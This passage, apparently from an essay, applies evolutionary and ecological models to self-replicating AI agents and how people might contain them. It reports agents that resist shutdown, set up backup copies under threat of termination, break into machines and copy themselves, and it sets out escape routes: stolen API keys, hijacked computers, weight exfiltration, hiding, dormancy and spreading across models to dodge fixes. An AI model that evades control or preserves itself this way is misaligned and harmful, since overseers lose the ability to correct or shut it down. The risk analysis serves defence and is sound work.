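Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the average change in the trait between a variant and its successors, weighted by the number of successors each variant leaves.

Suppose half the assistants on the market score 20 out of 100 for flattery and half score 40, so the average is 30. Each of the first kind leaves 1 successor, and each of the second leaves an average of 1.5 because users prefer that kind. Selection alone raises the average score to 32. If developers also retrain every successor to score 5 points lower, the average falls to 27. If retraining lowers each score by only 1 point, the average rises to 31 and will keep rising as long as the same differences last.

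In both cases users favour flattery and Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Whether flattery becomes more or less common depends on whether developers correct it faster than users select for it. For example, OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was reportedly popular with test users, but the company soon withdrew it.

Müller and colleagues argue that selection continues after a company releases a model. A platform may favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and attackers may favour skill at breaking into computers. Boudry answers that these harms come from people's aims, not from blind evolution. He draws a comparison with cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

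The distinction affects what people can do about the product, though the product is just as harmful either way. Regulators can change what is profitable for a tobacco company, and users can switch to a less flattering assistant. By contrast, rabbits and mosquitoes determined which strains of myxoma virus spread, and they don't respond to regulation or persuasion.

Hendrycks also expects people to keep systems that are hard to switch off. If a hospital can replace one AI tool in an afternoon but needs a year to replace another, the second is likely to stay in use longer. This alone would only cull the tools that are easy to replace. For difficulty of removal to build up over generations, new tools would have to inherit whatever made the old one hard to remove, perhaps because a company saw that it kept customers.

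### Selfishness needs more than three conditions

If selfish behaviour means behaviour that helps an agent's information to spread, selection favours it almost by definition, since fitness measures that spread. A gentle assistant that people copied a billion times for its gentleness would then count as selfish. Boudry and Friederich make this point with cocker spaniels. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders through floppy ears explains nothing beyond the fact that people like floppy ears.

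Hendrycks adds that selfish behaviour often comes at others' expense, and this is the part that needs evidence. A simple calculation shows why Lewontin's conditions can't supply it. Suppose agents that resist being switched off gain a share s more copies per generation than other agents, and developers find and remove a share d of them before they are copied. The trait spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1

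If a trait gives agents a 5% reproductive advantage, developers must catch just under 5% of the agents with that trait in each generation to stop it from spreading. If the advantage is 50%, they must catch a third. The agents meet the three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in fitness) whether or not developers catch enough of them. Predicting whether the trait will spread therefore also requires values for the advantage, s, and the share caught, d. Nobody has measured either for AI agents, and d could fall if agents became better at hiding.

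The biological cases support the same conclusion, since the mutant clones that take over a healthy oesophagus are mostly harmless and milder strains of myxoma virus outcompeted the deadliest one.

If people no longer control the copying, agents that take computing power or money from others could leave more copies, and nobody would deliberately remove them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that capable AI in such an environment would be a grave danger. But they expect selfish drives to appear only after many generations, and they think intelligent agents might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

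A released agent would also begin with whatever traits people gave it. A reader of Boudry notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. This is encouraging for agents with good habits, but an agent that criminals built to steal passwords would start with worse ones.

An earlier commentary, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, argues that for AI to replace humans by evolution, computers would have to replicate without any human help and continually get better at it. That is more than evolution requires, since Spiegelman's RNA evolved even though an experimenter had to move it from tube to tube. But the requirement is a reasonable description of what the ecosystem scenario would need to last without people.

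In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have broken into other machines to copy themselves without authorisation. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Their two sources support these claims less strongly than their summary suggests, because Pan's team had told its agent to keep a system running and Air's team had told its agents to break in. Neither experiment showed copies that varied and passed on their differences.

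Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use until someone turns it into measurements. They want risk assessments to cover the whole system around a model, not only the model's abilities. Useful measurements would include the share of copies that people approve, how faithfully copies inherit changes, and the reproduction number R of agents that copy themselves without human help. To tell whether a population was becoming more selfish, researchers would also have to record which agents left the most copies and how they did it.

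## Whether the same limits and remedies would stop AI agents

The replicators in the earlier cases lived on different things, and different things held them back.

| Replicator | What it lived on | Which restraint failed | What ended or slowed the growth | Eradicated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | The host's food and oxygen | Checks on cell division and survival | Treatment, crowding or the host's death | Sometimes; otherwise it dies with the host |
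| Dog tumour | Dogs that mate | Rejection of foreign cells | Tumours shrink; fewer dogs roam free | No |
| Cane toads | Native animals on new land | Distance, then predators, few of which can cope with the poison | Nothing has stopped them | No |
| Rabbits in Australia | Pasture | Distance, then predators, which farmers were killing | Myxoma virus, until resistance evolved | No |
| Cats on Marion Island | Mice and seabirds | Distance | A virus, then trapping and hunting | Yes, by 1991 |
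| Morris worm | Two types of computer | Its own check for other copies | Repairs to the software | Apparently, within weeks |
| Conficker | Windows computers without the patch | Patching | Slow loss of infected machines | Not after six years |
| AI agents | Computing power, electricity and often a paid account | In OpenAI's July 2026 test, the separation between agents | The company shut the tests down | No self-sustaining population known outside tests |

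Apart from individual tumours, people got rid of only the cats and the worm. Both occupied a limited space, neither could adapt to the remedy in time, and nobody released more of them.

### What agents live on

Invasive rabbits ate grass that grew without anyone supplying it. An AI agent needs processors, electricity and usually paid access to a company's model. Each of these has an owner who can cut it off without tracking down every copy of the agent.

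*The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, reports that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models from 12 to 30 June 2026 on national security grounds. The suspension would have stopped any runaway agent that could run only on those models, though that was not its aim. Ordinary users would also have lost access. To stop an agent without cutting them off, a provider has to know which accounts the agent uses.

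*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes ways for agents to get more computing power without permission. Agents could steal the keys that customers use to reach a provider's models, break into other people's computers and install a downloadable model, or copy their own weights to outside servers. A provider can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but it has no control over a model running on a hijacked computer, whose owner pays for the electricity.

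Criminals already use other people's computers in this way to mine cryptocurrency, which Crawley and Tanaka treat as a precedent. The owner can still switch the machine off but has to notice the intruder first. A large language model uses a lot of memory and processing power, so it should be easier to notice than Conficker, which went unnoticed or ignored on many machines for years.

Air and colleagues warn that once an agent leaves the infrastructure it started on and begins to replicate, there is "no single off switch". That is true of agents that copy their own weights from one hijacked machine to another, but if an agent consists of text files and rents its model, the model's provider can still shut it off. Air and colleagues also expect each generation of models to bring self-replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware, where containment is harder. The agents would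 still need computing power, but fewer companies could refuse to supply it.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that because AI and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that are vital to human survival. This follows only if nothing else stops the growth first. Mutant clones in the oesophagus also share resources with the body, but they run out of room while they are still mostly harmless. Agents would probably compete with people for processors long before they competed for anything people need to survive, which would give people a warning and a reason to act.

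Acting could be expensive, though, because people depend on the same computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a response in which people restore electricity but leave networks and consumer devices disconnected, which might contain a rogue AI. But the AI would probably not reveal itself, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything. If they replaced the network and the computers, they could be almost certain that the AI was gone. That is feasible for a few dozen servers but would be enormously expensive for millions of household devices.

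### Many failures before one success

Most escapes don't lead to runaway spread. Settlers brought rabbits to Australia more than 90 times before Thomas Austin's shipment, and none of those rabbits overran the continent. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestors and arrived when the country had more pasture. A statistician who assumed that his shipment was like the earlier ones could have put the chance of it overrunning the continent at no more than about 3%.

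The record for AI agents has the same weakness. No agent is known to have sustained itself by copying outside a laboratory, but most of that record comes from models that had little ability to copy themselves. In Palisade's tests, agents running one Claude model rarely managed to install a model on another machine, while agents running a Claude model released nine months later usually did.

The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If one escape in 1,000 led to a lasting population, the chance of at least one such population would be about 1% after ten escapes, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so they overstate the chance for a thousand copies of one agent, which are less independent than a thousand different agents. Air and colleagues think that people with few resources may soon be able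 to release self-replicating agents, which would increase the number and variety of attempts.

### A population threshold

Several researchers want to use ecology to predict whether a population of agents would grow. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. Ulrich, in the journal *AI and Ethics*, proposes thresholds for replication rates modelled on R0. Crawley and Tanaka's model gives a different indicator, the number of agents above which a population starts to grow.

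Their model builds on the Allee effect, in which animals do better when there are more of them. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a certain size shrinks and one above it grows.

In the model, N agents make one joint attempt per round to gain access to more computers. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile a share μ of the agents is lost each round because their budgets run out or somebody shuts them down. With τ as the length of a round, the population changes as

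τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

An agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so the reproduction number R is κp(N)/μ, and the population grows only if p(N) is above μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success, p(N), would not depend on N, so ten agents would have the same R as ten thousand.

Cooperation changes this because agents can divide up a search. Crawley and Tanaka treat breaking in as exploring a tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a constant factor and, they assume, solves a constant fraction of the cases that have failed so far. If the work done grows in proportion to the number of agents, then

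p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here N₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, p₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. With μ/κ at 0.2 and β at 0.035, the threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The 16 agents have an R of 0.5 and would die out, but 10,000 of the same agents would have a success rate of 28% and an R of 1.4. People applying a limit on R of the kind Ulrich proposes would therefore miss the danger if they measured R only in a small group.

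The model doesn't show how close real populations are to a threshold, and the threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this task. The threshold in the example would fall to 86 agents if β were 0.07 and rise to about 13,400 if β were 0.0175. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of cooperation on cybersecurity tasks involved at most 16 agents. They propose gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled settings and measuring how their success changes. Other researchers have found that success rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents, but they tested a different task, reproducing software.

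The equation also describes an average, which can differ from what usually happens. Suppose μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5. At the threshold, a population grows by 40% in one round out of five and shrinks by 10% in each of the others. After one round of growth and four of shrinkage, it has 0.9⁴ × 1.4, or about 92%, of its original size. Most populations at the threshold would therefore shrink, while a few lucky ones would grow enough to keep the average steady.

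If a threshold exists, it makes the defenders' work easier. Rabbits can recover from a 99% loss, but a population of cooperating agents that falls below its threshold will tend to die out without further effort. Shutting agents down faster also raises the threshold. In the example, doubling μ raises it from 463 agents to about 1.7 million. The model favours the agents by assuming that unclaimed computing power doesn't become scarce and that larger populations are no easier to detect.

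### One model, one flaw

Many agents run on the same few models, and this uniformity helps the defender. A provider that retrains a model or blocks a certain kind of request affects every agent that uses its service, whereas the myxoma virus had to reach each rabbit separately. The same reasoning underlies the monoculture argument about worms, in which uniform computers help the attacker.

Downloaded models don't receive such fixes, but they keep their flaws. If defenders found text that reliably made a particular model abandon its task, they could place it on likely targets, and every unaltered copy of the model would have the same weakness. An agent might protect itself by having a different model check what it reads.

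When agents are alike, the same fault can also appear in all of them at once. That may be why most of the OpenAI agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents that survive a fix can rebuild the population. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 agents run on one model, and a fix stops all 950. If the other 50 double every week, the population is back to 1,000 in just over four weeks, and the fix works on none of them. But if the agents depend on cooperation, as in Crawley and Tanaka's example, the remaining 50 have an R of about 0.7 and will probably die out.

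### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Müller and colleagues make the most pessimistic argument about remedies. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that an imperfect containment measure against something that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because the measure selects most strongly for ways to evade it. Their examples are antibiotics and, according to the HUN-REN Centre, pesticides. They conclude that people must keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

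A control measure breeds resistance only if some replicators survive it, the survivors have heritable differences that affect whether it works, and the favoured variants have enough time to spread. Rabbits met all three conditions during the myxomatosis epidemics and became much more resistant within seven generations. Copies of the Conficker worm survived for years, but they no longer varied after its creators lost control, and the number of infections declined. The cats on Marion Island varied, but hunters removed the survivors before any resistance could matter.

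Escape isn't certain even when all the ingredients are present. Baez-Ortega's team found no clear genetic sign of resistance in the dog tumour after decades of drug treatment. People have eradicated two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, although Boudry mentions only smallpox. Vaccination only had to hold R below 1 for every strain until the last chain of infection ended, which didn't require vaccinating every person or every cow.

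Imperfect control can therefore still work, but the further it brings R below 1, the less likely an escape becomes. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and one new copy in 100,000 has a change that lets it escape. If R is 0.5, the agents will make about 1,000 more copies before they die out, and the chance that any of them can escape is about 1%. If R is 0.95, they will make about 19,000 more, and the chance is about 17%. If R stays above 1, copies keep accumulating and an escape becomes almost certain.

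Agents that edit themselves deliberately could have a much higher chance of a useful change per copy. If that chance were one in 100 instead of one in 100,000, even the population with an R of 0.5 would be expected to produce about ten escapes. Müller and colleagues' claim is too general for organisms and ordinary worms, but much closer to the truth for agents like these.

How far the ingredients are present for AI agents depends on how the agents run:

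- There may be no survivors if all the agents use one provider and it closes their accounts together. Survivors are likely if the agents run downloaded models on machines whose owners don't know about them.
- Exact copies of the weights have no heritable differences. Agents that edit their own instructions do, as long as new copies start with the edited version. Rana and Singh would look for prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one copy to the next, together with some way of changing them. They cite an agent that revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, which provides the changes but not yet any descendants to inherit them.
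- Time is a matter of generations. Agents that copied their text files every half hour would go through 1,440 generations in a month. If each copy required two days of training, they would go through 15, which is still twice as many as the rabbits needed.

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that AI reproducing freely in the wild would be very hard to eradicate, and that attempts to eradicate it would select for evasion. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, and argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But a host species can avoid extinction and still be badly harmed. Tasmanian devils have survived so far but lost about two thirds of their number. The comparison with computer viruses is also less reassuring than it seems, because most of them change only when a person rewrites them.

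### Agents that can plan

The largest difference between AI agents and the earlier replicators is foresight. An agent that can predict what its defenders will do could avoid much of what stopped the others. The Morris worm was noticed because its copies piled up on machines it had already infected, but an agent could keep to one copy per machine. It could also spread its copies across several models so that no single fix would work on all of them, or stay inactive until people reconnected the network. Years without a sighting were good evidence that the cats on Marion Island were gone, but a similar period without activity would be much weaker evidence that an agent with a reason to hide was gone.

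Current agents differ in how they replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test with a threat of termination in which one agent set up a backup copy of its service, while another created more copies than it needed.

Foresight could also lead an agent not to spread. The agent might predict that copying itself would get it shut down, or that the people it works for would object. A tumour cell can't hold back for such reasons. Models often refused to copy themselves in Palisade's tests, though this may have been due to their training and not to any predicted consequence. If three out of four copies decline, each willing copy has to make four more to keep R at 1. This protection weakens if copies inherit willingness, because only the willing ones leave descendants.

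Defenders can plan too, and they can rehearse their response before anything has escaped, which nobody did before Austin's rabbits arrived. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants, acting as a committee of the US National Security Council, had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack.

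But foresight helps only if people act on it. Müller and colleagues warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, and Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long spread among wild animals, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI. Müller and colleagues reply that their comparison was about prevention, since people knew every plausible route by which a new animal disease could reach humans and could have restricted those routes before the pandemic. Patches for Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry also existed before those worms spread.

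Defenders could use AI as well. Boudry expects that people will need obedient AI systems to hunt down escaped ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses a similar proposal by Vermeer (2025) for a "hunter/killer AI", but warns that it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Vermeer also suggests "digital vermin", programs that would quickly occupy computers and compete with a rogue AI for resources, but is unsure whether they could compete with one. Similar competition does work in the mouse oesophagus, where mutant clones remove tiny tumours. The closest software precedent, the Welchia worm, removed the Blaster worm but disrupted the networks it was meant to help.

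The precedents are a weaker guide to an agent that plans its own spread, because they concern unplanned spread. Such an agent still needs computing power, and its numbers still fall if R stays below 1. But remedies that worked because a tumour or a toad couldn't anticipate them may not work against it. A closer precedent is the Conficker worm while its creators still controlled it. When defenders began to block the web addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, its creators released a version with far more addresses to choose from. The defenders still eventually cut them off from most of the infected machines.
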